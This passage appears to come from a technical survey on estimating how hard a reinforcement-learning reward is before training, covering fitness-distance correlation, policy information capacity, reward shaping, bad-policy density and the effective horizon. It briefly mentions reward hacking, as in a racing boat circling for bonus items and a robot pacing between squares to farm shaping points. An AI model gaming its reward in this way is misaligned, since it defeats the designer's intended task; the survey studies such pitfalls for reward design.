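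A ten-bit example shows how this can happen. Most strings score their number of zeros, so the general slope leads to 0000000000, the string farthest from the best one, 1111111111. The exceptions form a narrow ridge leading back. The strings 1000000000, 1100000000, 1110000000 and so on score 11, 12, 13 and so on, up to 20 for 1111111111. The correlation over all 1,024 strings is about +0.77, far into the deceptive range. But a hill climber that changes one bit at a time always reaches the best string, because it either meets the ridge on its way to 0000000000 or joins it there, then follows it to the top.

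A scatter plot of score against distance would not reveal whether the reward is deceptive, because it shows how many strings have each score at each distance but not which strings are neighbours. Rearranging the high scores among strings at the same distances leaves the plot unchanged. In the ten-bit example, only about one such arrangement in nine billion keeps the high-scoring strings in an unbroken path. Quick and colleagues also found that many functions shared each of their plots, and that most of those functions were hard to optimise.

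Scatter plots can still help in other cases. Beaudoin and colleagues combined trap functions with plateaus of equal score on 16-bit strings. In the deceptive version, the score fell from 1 at the best string to 0 at a quarter of the maximum distance, then rose to 0.9 at the far end. In the easy version, the low point was at three quarters of the maximum distance. Larger plateaus moved the correlation between score and distance towards zero in both versions. They also made the deceptive problem easier for a genetic algorithm and the easy one harder, until the algorithm solved each in about 70% of runs. At that point the correlation gave no information about performance, but the scatter plot predicted the good results.

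### What "distance" means for policies

Using the measure on a reward for reinforcement learning requires a definition of distance between policies. The distance between their parameters is easy to compute, and parameters are what a training update changes. But very different parameters can produce identical behaviour. In a network with a single layer of 64 hidden units, the units can be reordered in about 10^89 ways without changing any output. An enormous number of parameter settings therefore produce the best behaviour, and the distance to just one of them is not very informative. Rahn and colleagues found that a single update can lead to a wide range of returns, so small distances are unreliable too.

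Comparing action choices removes the problem of reordered units. The tester presents both policies with the same situations and counts how often they choose differently, or measures the difference between their probabilities if they choose partly at random. The result depends on which situations the tester presents, and it doesn't reflect how much each difference affects performance. A walking robot that differs from the best policy at one step in a thousand may fall over, while one that starts with its left foot instead of its right may differ at almost every step and walk just as well.

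The remaining option is to compare outcomes, such as where a robot ends up or which rooms it has cleaned. Outcomes are closest to what the designer cares about, but someone still has to choose which features to compare. The learner may also have to change a lot to get from one outcome to a similar one.

### Rewards that lead into a dead end

Two parallel horizontal corridors are separated by a wall and join only at their left ends. Each has ten squares, numbered 0 to 9 from the left. The goal is square 9 of the upper corridor, and a robot starts on square 4 of the lower one. The robot's reward is minus the number of squares, horizontal plus vertical, between its final position and the goal, ignoring the wall.

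The reward is −6 at the start. Each step to the right adds 1 until the robot reaches the dead end directly below the goal, where the reward is −1. To reach the goal, the robot must instead go left, which lowers the reward to −10, and then follow the upper corridor back to the right. No square except the goal has a higher reward than the dead end.

Suppose a tester takes twenty policies, one ending its attempt on each square. If the tester measures direct distance to the goal, the correlation is necessarily −1 and the reward looks easy, because the reward is just that distance with its sign changed. With walking distance, *r* is about −0.15, on the border between easy and difficult. This figure combines a correlation of −1 in the upper corridor with one of +1 in the lower corridor. Altenberg mentions a similar case among Jones's test problems, where the two halves cancelled out but the structure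 was visible as an X shape in the scatter plot. Early training depends on the lower corridor, where the robot starts and every increase in reward leads it away from the goal.

Researchers often test evolved neural networks on mazes with deceptive rewards. A neuroevolution textbook from Packt explains that scoring a robot by its distance from the goal can work in a simple maze, but in harder mazes it creates several traps that mislead the search.

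Rewarding progress towards the goal is a form of reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to a task that would otherwise reward only success. *Fitness Landscape Features and Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning Policy Spaces* (du Preez-Wilkinson and Gallagher, 2020) combines reward shaping with landscape measures, treating policies as the candidates. The corridors show why the combination is useful. Without shaping, only one square in twenty gives any reward, so the task is a needle. Shaping by direct distance adds a slope, but it points the wrong way for a robot in the lower corridor. Shaping by walking distance would give a correct slope everywhere, but the designer would have to work out the route first.

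### Demonstrations in place of a known optimum

For most tasks nobody can write down the best policy, but a person may be able to demonstrate good behaviour. Distance from the nearest demonstration can then stand in for distance from the optimum. This assumes that the demonstrations are close to the best behaviour, that they cover the different good ways of doing the task, and that the system in training can do what the demonstrator did. If the policy finds a better method than the demonstrator's, it earns a high reward far from any demonstration, which makes the reward look more deceptive. Reference solutions for a language model have the same weakness, since a correct proof by another method may have few words in common with the reference.

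A demonstration also records the order of events, so a designer can replay it and see whether the reward rises along the way. In the corridors, the shortest demonstration takes 14 steps. The reward falls for the first four and does not exceed its starting value until the ninth. Yet the correlation between reward and the number of steps remaining is −0.83, which counts as easy, because the ten steps where the reward rises outweigh the four where it falls. Plotting the reward step by step reveals the problem, since the fall comes where training has to begin. A temporary fall means that a learner cannot rely on small improvements, though one that tries whole routes may still find the goal by chance.

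Replaying demonstrations tests the reward only along the demonstrated route, so it cannot detect high-scoring behaviour elsewhere, the usual source of reward hacking. In the boat race described earlier, a demonstrated lap might well have earned points steadily. The test would have exposed the fault only if the sample had also included a boat that circled for bonus items, far from the demonstrated route, and scored higher.

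### Searching for novelty instead of reward

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search in 2008 for problems where the reward leads into such traps. The algorithm keeps an archive of earlier outcomes and scores each new policy by the average distance between its outcome and the few most similar ones. It then varies the policies with the most unusual outcomes and separately checks whether any policy has reached the goal. The reward cannot mislead the search because it plays no part in choosing which policies to vary.

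Suppose the archive contains squares 4 to 9 of the lower corridor, and novelty is the average distance to the two nearest archived outcomes. Another policy that ends in the dead end is at distance 0 from one archived outcome and 1 from another, so it scores 0.5. A policy that ends on square 2 is at distances 2 and 3, so it scores 2.5. The search now favours moving left, although the reward is lower there. Once the archive covers the lower corridor, the only new outcomes are in the upper one, and eventually a policy reaches the goal, even though the novelty score never uses the goal's position.

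Novelty search works well here because only twenty outcomes are possible. If the designer described outcomes by the angle of every joint, the robot could keep producing new ones by waving its arms on the starting square. So although novelty search does not depend on the reward, it still needs a good measure of distance between outcomes.

A short novelty search could also provide the sample for a fitness-distance correlation, since its policies should cover a wider range of outcomes than random ones. In the corridors, the sample might include both the dead end and part of the route around the wall, which would be enough for a designer with a map to see that the reward points the wrong way. The search would take more computation than drawing policies at random. Smith and colleagues' warning also applies here, because a search thorough enough to include the goal has already solved the task.

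## Can randomly chosen policies show how hard a task is?

To test a reward with random policies, the tester only looks at the spread of returns across many untrained networks. This doesn't require a known goal or a demonstration of good behaviour, whereas fitness-distance correlation requires at least one of them.

*Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu, 2020) turned random guessing into a standard procedure. The idea came from Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio, who had used it nearly twenty years earlier to show that some popular tests of sequence learning were trivial. Oller and colleagues tested three small network designs, the largest with two layers of four units. For each design, they generated 10,000 networks by drawing every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ran each network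 for 20 rollouts. The five test tasks were classic control exercises such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. The whole experiment took less than 20 hours on one 32-core machine.

Three plots summarise the returns. The first is a histogram of the networks' average returns. The second ranks the networks by average return, from worst to best. A smooth slope suggests that a learner can improve gradually, a jump suggests separate kinds of behaviour with little in between, and a long level stretch is a plateau. The third plots the variance of each network's returns against their average, which shows how much the returns depend on luck. Networks with middling averages typically succeed from some starting positions and fail from others, so a few rollouts may not reveal whether a change of policy helped.

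Over 3% of the random networks solved CartPole, the pole-balancing task. If each guess succeeds with probability *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* guesses on average, or about 33 here. A hundred guesses would include at least one success about 95% of the time. Oller and colleagues concluded that CartPole is probably too easy to test sophisticated algorithms.

In MountainCar, by contrast, most random networks never got the underpowered car to the top of the hill. The car loses a point for every step until it gets there, up to a limit of 200. For the same task and reward, scores depended on whether the networks had bias terms, which are constants added to each unit's input. With bias terms, at least 99.9% of the networks scored the minimum of −200. Without them, the best 0.1% averaged −149 or better.

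Oller and colleagues did not settle how well such plots predict the performance of different training algorithms. They also chose not to reduce difficulty to a single number, because they thought any such number would be incomplete.

### Two measures based on information

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, proposed two such numbers. Policy information capacity (PIC) is the mutual information between randomly drawn policy parameters and the return they produce:

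*I*(*R*; Θ) = *H*(*R*) − E[*H*(*R* | θ)]

*R* is the return, Θ is the random parameters, and θ is one draw of them. *H* is entropy, which measures unpredictability and equals −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible return. The first term is the entropy of returns across all policies and rollouts. The second is the entropy of a single policy's returns, averaged over policies. The difference is the part of the unpredictability that the choice of policy explains.

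Suppose there are only two policies, each drawn half the time. One always returns 0 and the other always returns 1. Across all rollouts, 0 and 1 are equally common, so *H*(*R*) is ln 2, or about 0.69. Once the policy is known, the return is certain, so the second term is 0 and PIC is ln 2. If each policy instead returns 0 half the time and 1 half the time, *H*(*R*) is still ln 2, but knowing the policy doesn't help predict the return, so the second term is also ln 2 and PIC is 0. If one policy returns 1 three quarters of the time and the other returns 1 only one quarter of the time, with both otherwise returning 0, PIC is about 0.13.

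A high PIC should help training because good policies should be easier to tell from bad ones. If returns are normally distributed, the chance of ranking two policies wrongly after *n* rollouts each is at most exp(−*n*/2 × (gap between their means / sum of their standard deviations)²). With a gap of 1 and standard deviations of 1, this limit is about 29% after 10 rollouts and under 1% after 40. A high PIC suggests wide gaps and small standard deviations, but doesn't guarantee either for a particular pair of policies.

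To estimate PIC, the tester draws *N* networks, runs each for *M* rollouts, and divides the range from the lowest to the highest observed return into *B* equal bins. The tester then counts the returns in each bin, first for all networks together and then for each separately, and calculates the two entropies from these counts. Furuta and colleagues used 100,000 bins.

PIC treats high and low returns alike, so differences among terrible policies count as much as differences among good ones. The second measure, policy-optimal information capacity (POIC), replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable for whether a rollout was optimal. A rollout with return *r* counts as optimal with probability

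exp((*r* − *r*_max)/η)

where *r*_max is the highest possible return and η, the temperature, sets how strict the standard is. With η = 10, a return 10 points below the maximum counts as optimal with a probability of 37%, and a return 50 points below with less than 1%. Averaging over a policy's rollouts gives its probability of acting optimally. POIC is the entropy of the average probability across policies, minus the average of the policies' own entropies.

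The temperature is arbitrary, so Furuta and colleagues searched for the value that made POIC largest on each task. Each task therefore has its own standard of near-optimal behaviour. POIC needs no bins, but its estimate is biased. Suppose every policy has the same 50% chance of an optimal rollout, so that the true POIC is 0. After one rollout each, every policy appears to have either a 0% or a 100% chance, and the estimate is ln 2, the highest possible value. With *M* rollouts per policy, the error shrinks to about 1/(2*M*). For 1,000 rollouts that is 0.0005, which is as large as many of the published values.

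### Comparison with trained agents

Furuta and colleagues tested both measures on thirteen simulated tasks: the five classic control tasks and eight that involved moving simulated bodies and arms. To measure difficulty independently, they collected the results of many trained agents. For each classic task, they trained agents with 23 combinations of algorithm and settings. For the others, they added published results to their own runs, giving up to 17 sets of results per task. They then averaged the returns and rescaled them so that 0 was the worst return of any random network and 1 was the best return on record.

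The table shows how several quantities correlated with this score. A higher score means an easier task.

| Quantity | Correlation with trained agents' score |
|---|---|
| POIC | 0.81 |
| Variance of random policies' returns | 0.37 |
| Average return of random policies, rescaled | 0.14 |
| PIC | −0.30 |
| Entropy of returns, *H*(*R*) | −0.35 |
| Number of action dimensions | −0.54 |

Only POIC's correlation, 0.81, was statistically significant. It was still 0.78 without the three tasks where POIC was highest, but with only thirteen tasks, the 95% confidence interval around 0.81 runs from about 0.46 to 0.94. PIC's correlation had the wrong sign, and the number of action dimensions would have predicted difficulty better than PIC did, contrary to the abstract's claim that both measures had higher correlations than the alternatives.

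POIC mostly separated an easy group of tasks from a hard one. The five tasks with the highest trained scores all had POIC values among the top six. Among the other eight, the rank correlation between POIC and the trained agents' score was only 0.02. Their scores were fairly close together, which makes them hard to rank, but bias may also have contributed, because six of the eight had POIC values below 0.0005, the amount that 1,000 rollouts can add by chance.

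The difficulty score has its own problems. In MountainCar with continuous control, the car gets 100 points for reaching the top and loses a small number of points whenever it uses its engine. A car that never moves scores 0, which is more than a car that uses its engine without reaching the top, so the reward is deceptive for an untrained agent. In 16 of the 23 training combinations, the agents ended with an average return of 0.00. Yet standing still counts as about 0.5 on the rescaled score, because some random networks lost nearly 100 points by using the engine. Of the 13 tasks, this one had the highest PIC and the third-highest POIC.

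The measurements also took a lot of computation. Furuta and colleagues used 56 network designs, with 1,000 random networks of each design and 1,000 rollouts per network, or 56 million rollouts per task. For the HalfCheetah, whose rollouts last 1,000 steps, that is nearly 19,000 times the three million steps in one of their training runs. Random networks need no gradient calculations and can run in parallel, and testing one design would take only a fifty-sixth of the total. But much smaller samples may not work. On a toy task with five states, 100 networks with 100 rollouts each were too few to estimate POIC properly. *Towards a Unified Framework for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), which separately proposes rating tasks with uniformly sampled policies, also warns that the number needed may be very large.

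### Choosing a reward without training

Furuta and colleagues had more success comparing several rewards for the same task, which is what a designer usually wants to do. They tested sixteen rewards on each of two tasks, moving an arm to a target and moving a point through a maze. Some rewards were based on the distance to the goal, either directly or as a fraction that rises steeply near it. Others were sparse, with a penalty for every step outside a given radius of the goal. They calculated PIC and POIC from small random networks, then trained agents with PPO for 500,000 steps on each reward. Both measures correlated positively and significantly with the trained agents' rescaled scores.

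For the arm, a sparse reward with a tiny target radius of 0.01 had a PIC of 0.024 and a score of 0.009, while a plain distance reward had a PIC of about 0.80 and a score of about 0.51. Multiplying the distance reward by factors from 0.5 to 5 barely changed either figure. The PIC results for the maze are less reliable because the published table gives every sparse reward there a PIC identical to its score to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

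In both tasks, the reward with the highest POIC also had the best score. Both were sparse rewards with the largest target radius, so they required the least precision from the agent. The score measures how well an agent maximized the reward it was given, whether or not it got close to the goal. Furuta and colleagues acknowledge this and advise choosing a reward that is easy to optimise and accurately reflects success. A designer who selected rewards by POIC alone would tend to make the task easier by lowering the standard for success.

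The measures were much less consistent for choosing a network. Across seven network designs for the two-legged Walker2d, the correlation between PIC and trained performance was +0.78 when the initial weights came from a standard normal distribution and −0.97 with a common alternative called Xavier uniform initialisation.

### Robot arms of known difficulty

The thirteen benchmark tasks had too little in common for anyone to say in advance which of two should be harder. In *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) compared three tasks whose order of difficulty could be predicted. In each, a simulated arm on a flat surface had to move its tip to a random target. The first arm had a single 1-metre link, the second had a single 1.65-metre link, and the third had two links totalling 1.65 metres. The tasks should get harder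 in that order, because a longer link magnifies any error in the joint's angle and a second joint makes the movement harder to coordinate.

Each arm had two versions of the reward. The dense version penalised the squared distance to the target and the effort used at every step. The sparse version gave 0 when the tip was within 5 centimetres of the target and −1 at every other step. Nkhumise and colleagues trained agents on all six tasks with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm for continuous control. The results confirmed the expected order of the arms and showed that dense rewards were easier. With the sparse reward, the algorithm could solve the two-link task only when combined with a technique that learns from failed attempts by treating the places they reached as goals.

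They then ran 10,000 random networks on each task, with 500 rollouts per network. Higher values are supposed to mean easier tasks.

| Arm | PIC, dense | PIC, sparse | POIC, dense | POIC, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link, 1.00 m | 4.005 | 0.085 | 0.0026 | 0.0020 |
| One link, 1.65 m | 4.153 | 0.071 | 0.0041 | 0.0012 |
| Two links, 1.65 m | 4.200 | 0.046 | 0.0007 | 0.0009 |

Both measures ranked the three arms correctly by difficulty when rewards were sparse. With dense rewards, PIC reversed the order and POIC swapped the two single-link arms. For each arm, PIC correctly rated the dense reward as easier than the sparse one. POIC did so for the single-link arms but rated the sparse reward as easier for the two-link arm.

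A further task added an obstacle to the two-link arm's workspace and a penalty of 1,000 for hitting it. In training, this task proved harder than the same task without an obstacle. PIC fell to 3.671, consistent with the greater difficulty, but POIC rose to 0.0213, the highest value in the study. The returns of the random policies fell into two bands, depending on whether the arm hit the obstacle. With such a large penalty, most rollouts without a collision look nearly optimal, so POIC probably depended much more on whether the arm avoided the obstacle than on whether it reached the target.

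### Why the measures fail

One problem with PIC is that its estimate depends on the number of bins. Suppose the policy has no influence on the return, and every network draws its returns uniformly from the same continuous range. The true PIC is then 0. With 100,000 bins and enough networks, the estimate of *H*(*R*) approaches ln 100,000, or 11.5. But 500 rollouts from a single network can occupy at most 500 bins, so the estimate of that network's entropy cannot exceed ln 500, or 6.2. The estimated PIC is therefore about 5.3, which is higher than any value in the table and far larger than the difference between 4.153 and 4.200. With ten bins, the same data would give an estimate of about 0.01.

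Sparse rewards largely avoid the problem because an arm's return is then a whole number between −50 and 0, and 500 rollouts are enough to estimate how often each value occurs. This may explain why PIC ordered the arms correctly with sparse rewards, and also why Furuta and colleagues found a negative correlation. Five of their thirteen tasks have whole-number returns, and all five had a lower PIC than any of the other eight. Yet four of them were among the five tasks with the highest trained scores. PIC seems to have distinguished whole-number returns from continuous ones more than easy tasks from hard ones. On Pendulum, which has continuous returns, the average entropy of a single policy was estimated at 6.81, close to 6.91, the highest estimate that 1,000 rollouts can give.

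The comparison of POIC between dense and sparse rewards for the two-link arm is doubtful for a similar reason. With 500 rollouts, sampling error can add about 0.001 to the estimate, which is more than either of the POIC values being compared. Nkhumise and colleagues resampled their data 1,000 times and found the differences between tasks statistically significant, but every resample contains the same bias.

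Another weakness, which better estimates would not correct, is that random networks may never come close to good behaviour. With dense rewards, none of the random policies for the single-link arms averaged close to the maximum. PIC then describes differences among poor policies, and these differences may be unrelated to how easily a learner finds a good policy.

The result also depends on how the tester draws the networks. The distribution of random weights determines the region of policies that the test covers, and training can leave this region quickly. In Furuta and colleagues' experiments with evolution strategies, both measures rose while the policy was improving and gradually fell after its performance levelled off. Trying several distributions is sensible, but agreement between them proves little. Nkhumise and colleagues varied the weights' distribution and the network's size and obtained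 similar return distributions, so all these versions probably covered much the same region. The network's input matters too. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, found that the same task can be far harder for an agent that sees pixels than for one that receives the state as a short list of numbers.

Neither measure shows whether the reward leads towards the goal. In the two corridors described earlier, suppose one policy ends on each of the twenty squares. PIC is 0.20 if only the goal gives a reward, 2.37 if the reward is based on direct distance, and 3.00 if it is based on walking distance. The low value for the goal-only reward correctly indicates that it is almost flat, but the value for the direct-distance reward is high even though that reward is deceptive. Reversing the sign of the walking-distance reward makes the dead end the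 best place to stop, but PIC stays at 3.00. POIC doesn't change either, because it measures closeness to the highest return, whatever behaviour earns it.

Nkhumise and colleagues suggest three improvements. Networks with built-in movement patterns would cover more useful behaviour, but the result would depend on the patterns chosen. The measurement could be repeated around the current policy as it changes during training, but it would then no longer be a test before training. Measuring how far random policies are from the best one requires knowing the best policy, as fitness-distance correlation does.

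### What random policies can still show

The plots of returns showed task difficulty better than the single numbers did. In Nkhumise and colleagues' plots, returns were less spread out for two-link arms than for single-link arms, and barely spread out at all for the two-link arm with a sparse reward, which matched the training results. The plots did not distinguish the two single-link arms, which differ only in length. Looking at the plots also helps prevent mistakes like the one with the obstacle, where the two bands of returns were plainly visible.

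Random policies are most informative when their results are at one of two extremes. If a few percent of them solve the task, as on CartPole, the task is easy for the kind of network used. If they all earn the same return, the reward is flat around a random starting point, and the designer can change the reward or plan for much more exploration before training.

Training can succeed even when every random policy gets poor returns. On the one-legged hopper, random policies averaged 0.007 on Furuta and colleagues' rescaled score, while trained agents averaged 0.619, the sixth-highest of the thirteen tasks. As long as returns differ a little in a useful direction, a learner can accumulate small improvements, which independent guesses cannot do. The robot task that Smith, Husbands and O'Shea described is another example. The spread of returns also does not show how many steps ahead a learner must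 look to recognize a good action, which theorists describe with a quantity called the effective horizon.

For language models, the random draws have to start from trained weights. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes RandOpt, a method by Gan and Isola that adds random noise of several sizes to a pretrained model's weights and scores each altered model on a small set of examples. The results can differ greatly from those for random networks. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that on some tasks most of the altered models were more accurate than the original, and suggests that this may partly explain why training on random or spurious rewards sometimes works. A spread of scores around a pretrained model can therefore reflect how the model was trained as much as the quality of the reward. RandOpt uses the scores to find better models, and whether they also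 predict how reinforcement learning will go would need separate testing. Measuring the reward variance over the unaltered model's own answers is also simpler.

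## What does theory say can be computed in advance?

Random policies give only a sample of what can happen in a task. Theorists usually assume they have a complete description, called a Markov decision process, which lists every state (a situation the learner can be in), every action, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. They can then calculate the difficulty of the task rather than estimate it from random trials.

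A chain of five squares is small enough to work through by hand. A robot starts on square 1 and can step left or right, though a step left from square 1 leaves it where it is. Reaching square 5, the goal, earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Every other step earns 0.

### Adding information without changing the goal

A learner that judges actions only by their immediate reward finds a difference on square 4, where a step right earns 1 and a step left earns 0. On squares 1 to 3 both actions earn 0, so it has no reason to prefer either. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential-based reward shaping to help in such cases. The designer gives each state a number φ, its potential, and changes the reward for a step from state *s* to state *s*′:

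shaped reward = original reward − φ(*s*) + φ(*s*′)

If rewards are discounted, the formula multiplies φ(*s*′) by the discount factor. In the chain, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so that squares 1 to 5 have potentials of −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. A step from square 2 to square 3 then earns −2 − (−3) = +1, and the step back earns −1. The step into the goal earns 2. Moving right earns more than moving left on every square, so even a one-step learner can find the goal.

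The best policy stays the same because the additions cancel out. Any walk that returns to its starting square gains nothing overall, and every route from square 1 to the goal gains exactly 4. If the designer added 1 for each step towards the goal but subtracted nothing for steps back, the robot could collect points forever by pacing between two squares, like the boat that circled for bonus items. With a time limit, a failed attempt that stops on square 3 has gained 2 and one that stops on square 1 has gained 0, although both originally earned nothing. To preserve the ranking of all policies exactly, the potential must have the same value wherever an attempt ends.

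This guarantee holds for any potential, including a harmful one. If the potential equals the distance to the goal, each step towards the goal loses a point. The best policy is unchanged, but a one-step learner walks away from the goal. A potential based on direct distance would mislead it in the same way in the two corridors described earlier. Shaping therefore keeps a reward correct, but whether it makes the reward more informative depends on the potential.

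### Counting steps and lost reward

One common measure of difficulty is the diameter, which is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that average is largest. It doesn't depend on the reward. The corridors have a diameter of 19, the number of steps from the dead end to the goal, whether the reward uses direct distance, walking distance or only the goal.

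The diameter is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is to explore. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (Conserva and Rauber, 2022) compared it with the losses of a well-tuned learner in small grid worlds. The diameter rose faster than the losses when the learner's actions were made less reliable, but more slowly than the losses when squares were added to the grid.

Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, count lost reward instead of steps. The cost of each step is the highest possible reward minus the reward received. For every pair of states, they find the lowest expected total cost of getting from the first to the second under any policy. The maximum expected hitting cost is the largest of these values.

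Their example has two states and a maximum reward of 1. With the numbers they suggest, every step earns 0.89 in the first state and 0.90 in the second, whether the learner tries to stay or to switch. An attempt to switch succeeds 5% of the time, so switching takes 20 steps on average, which is the diameter. The hitting cost is 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 from the first state to the second and 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 in the other direction, so the maximum is 2.2. Setting the second state's potential 0.1 above the first's changes the average reward for trying to switch to 0.895 in both states, while staying still earns 0.89 in the first and 0.90 in the second. The reward now favours the better action in both states, and the hitting cost is 2.1 in both directions.

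This is a small improvement, and Dai and Walter proved that in a large class of tasks, shaping can at most halve or double the maximum hitting cost. Shaping lowers the hitting cost from one state to another by exactly as much as it raises the hitting cost of the return trip. The sum of the two stays the same, so the larger one cannot fall below half of that sum.

The theorem requires a finite hitting cost, shaped rewards that stay between 0 and the original maximum, and a best policy whose average reward is below the maximum. The chain shows why the last condition matters. Suppose the robot earns the maximum reward of 1 on every step it stays at the goal and 0.5 on every other step. Reaching the goal from square 1 then costs 4 × 0.5 = 2. With a potential of minus half the distance to the goal, each step towards the goal earns 1, so the cost falls from 2 to 0.

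Hitting cost matters most for algorithms such as UCRL2, which explores by assuming the best about actions it has rarely tried. Dai and Walter proved that UCRL2's total loss compared with the best policy grows at most in proportion to the hitting cost, a tighter limit than the earlier one based on the diameter. They note that shaping might help other algorithms more. The one-step learner in the chain is an obvious example. Difficulty depends on the search method, as in Altenberg's counterexample. Dai and Walter advise first defining a reward that faithfully expresses the task, and only then adding knowledge through a potential.

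### How good the right action looks to the learner

Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a criterion that takes the learner into account. It requires a target policy, usually a near-optimal one, which acts as an expert. The criterion is an average over the states and actions that the learner currently produces:

informativeness = average of *w* × *E* × *L*

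*E* is the expert's estimate of how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour in a given state, under the original reward. *L* is how much better the action looks to a learner that adds up the new reward over the next *h* steps. The weight *w* is how often the expert visits the state times the probability that the learner chooses the action.

Suppose the robot on square 2 steps left or right equally often, and the expert values a step right 0.2 more than a step left. *E* is then +0.1 for right and −0.1 for left. With *h* = 1 and a reward only at the goal, *L* is 0 for both actions, so the square contributes nothing. After shaping, *L* is +1 for right and −1 for left, so *E* × *L* is +0.1 for both. If the potential had the wrong sign, *E* × *L* would be −0.1 for both. Unlike PIC, this criterion can distinguish a reward from its reverse, because the expert's values show which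 action is better.

Looking further ahead partly makes up for a sparse reward. With *h* = 2, the goal also affects the choice on square 3, where a step right followed by a random step reaches the goal half the time. That chance falls to a quarter on square 2 with *h* = 3 and an eighth on square 1 with *h* = 4. In a long chain, a distant goal makes too small a difference to detect among random outcomes.

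Devidze and colleagues tested the criterion by designing rewards with it for two small navigation tasks. The learner had to reach a goal in one of four rooms in the first task, and fetch a key before going to the goal in the second. The algorithm repeatedly chose the reward with the highest informativeness for the learner's current policy, under a separate condition that kept the intended policy optimal. Averaged over 40 and 30 runs respectively, learners reached good behaviour much faster than with the original reward or two other designed rewards. One of those two came from a criterion the same group published in 2021, which did not consider the learner's current policy (Devidze, 2024, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*).

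The experiments support the criterion as a tool for designing rewards, but they did not test whether a single calculation before training predicts how fast a learner will improve on a fixed reward. The criterion also gives zero weight to states that the expert never visits, so a large reward in a room off the expert's route does not affect the result, even if the learner would go there and stay. It also requires an expert that already performs the task well, which most designers don't have.

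### Counting bad policies

*Bad-Policy Density* (Abel, Allen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a measure that requires a threshold for acceptable performance but no expert. The measure is the share of policies whose expected return from the starting state is at or below the threshold, counting only policies that always choose the same action in the same state. The chain has two actions on each of four squares, so it has 16 such policies. Only the policy that steps right on every square reaches the goal, so with a threshold of 0 the density is 15/16, or about 94%.

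Shaping that preserves the ranking of policies raises all 16 returns by the same amount. If the threshold rises with them, the density stays at 94%, even though a one-step learner can now solve a task it previously could not. Abel and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of their measure, along with the arbitrary choice of threshold. They suggest plotting the density for every threshold instead of choosing one.

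They also proved that calculating the density is NP-hard, even with a complete description of the task. No known method solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This makes a task's difficulty harder to calculate than its best policy, which standard planning methods find in polynomial time.

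Drawing policies at random gives an estimate of the density, and about 18,400 draws are enough to come within one percentage point of the true value 95% of the time. But interesting tasks are likely to have densities very close to 100%. In a chain of 21 squares, about one policy in a million reaches the goal, so a sample of 18,400 will almost certainly contain only failures. The resulting estimate of 100% is accurate to within one point but does not show whether the task has any solution. Abel and colleagues describe a way to estimate small shares accurately, but it needs samples from a special set of policies, and they only suspect that an efficient method of drawing them exists.

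### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, started from the results of practical algorithms. They assembled 155 tasks without randomness: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection, and 33 grid worlds. They used a program to list every state of each task, up to tens of millions, so that they could calculate theoretical measures exactly. They then trained agents on each task for five million steps with PPO and with DQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action.

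In 104 of the 155 tasks, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest average return, assuming that every later action is random. PPO found the best policy in 80 of these 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

The chain has the property. With four steps allowed, an agent that steps right first and then moves at random reaches the goal one time in eight, while an agent that steps left first never reaches it. A task with a narrow bridge does not have the property. Crossing is the best choice for a robot that walks straight, but a robot that moves at random falls off, so the averages favour a long detour. Such a task requires some planning before the random behaviour begins.

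Laidlaw and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm. At each decision, it tries every sequence of the next *k* actions, follows each sequence with *m* random rollouts, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average. For a task with *A* actions and *T* steps, it needs *T*² × *A*^*k* × *m* steps in total. The effective horizon *H* combines planning and sampling in one number:

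*H* = *k* + log_*A* *m*

Here *m* is the smallest number of rollouts that lets the algorithm find the best policy at least half the time, and *k* is the value that minimizes *H*. The total becomes *T*² × *A*^*H*. With four actions, one step of planning and 64 rollouts, *H* is 1 + 3 = 4, and a 50-step task needs 640,000 steps of experience.

If only one sequence of actions earns any reward, *H* is about as large as *T*, and the learner may have to try almost every sequence. If every correct action earns 1 until the first mistake, *H* barely grows with *T*. Delaying those rewards until the end of the attempt doesn't change *H*, because the random rollouts run to the end and collect them, so a delayed reward can still be informative. For the first 50 steps of the game Freeway, *H* is at most 10.2, which implies a limit of about 180 million steps, compared with about 10^25 for the worst possible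 task of that size. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

The table shows how well several limits on training time matched the time PPO and DQN actually took. The rank correlations cover only the tasks each algorithm solved, 95 for PPO and 117 for DQN.

| Limit | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case for the task's size | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Number of states and actions | 0.26 | 0.31 |
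| Time for random actions to try everything | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Steps of reward needed to choose well | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The times that PPO and DQN took correlated at 0.77 with each other, so the effective horizon predicted each algorithm's time about as well as the other algorithm's time did. It also predicted with 86% accuracy whether each algorithm would solve a task at all. That is a large improvement for PPO, where always predicting success would be right 61% of the time, but a smaller one for DQN, where it would be right 75% of the time. Both accuracies are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on the same tasks.

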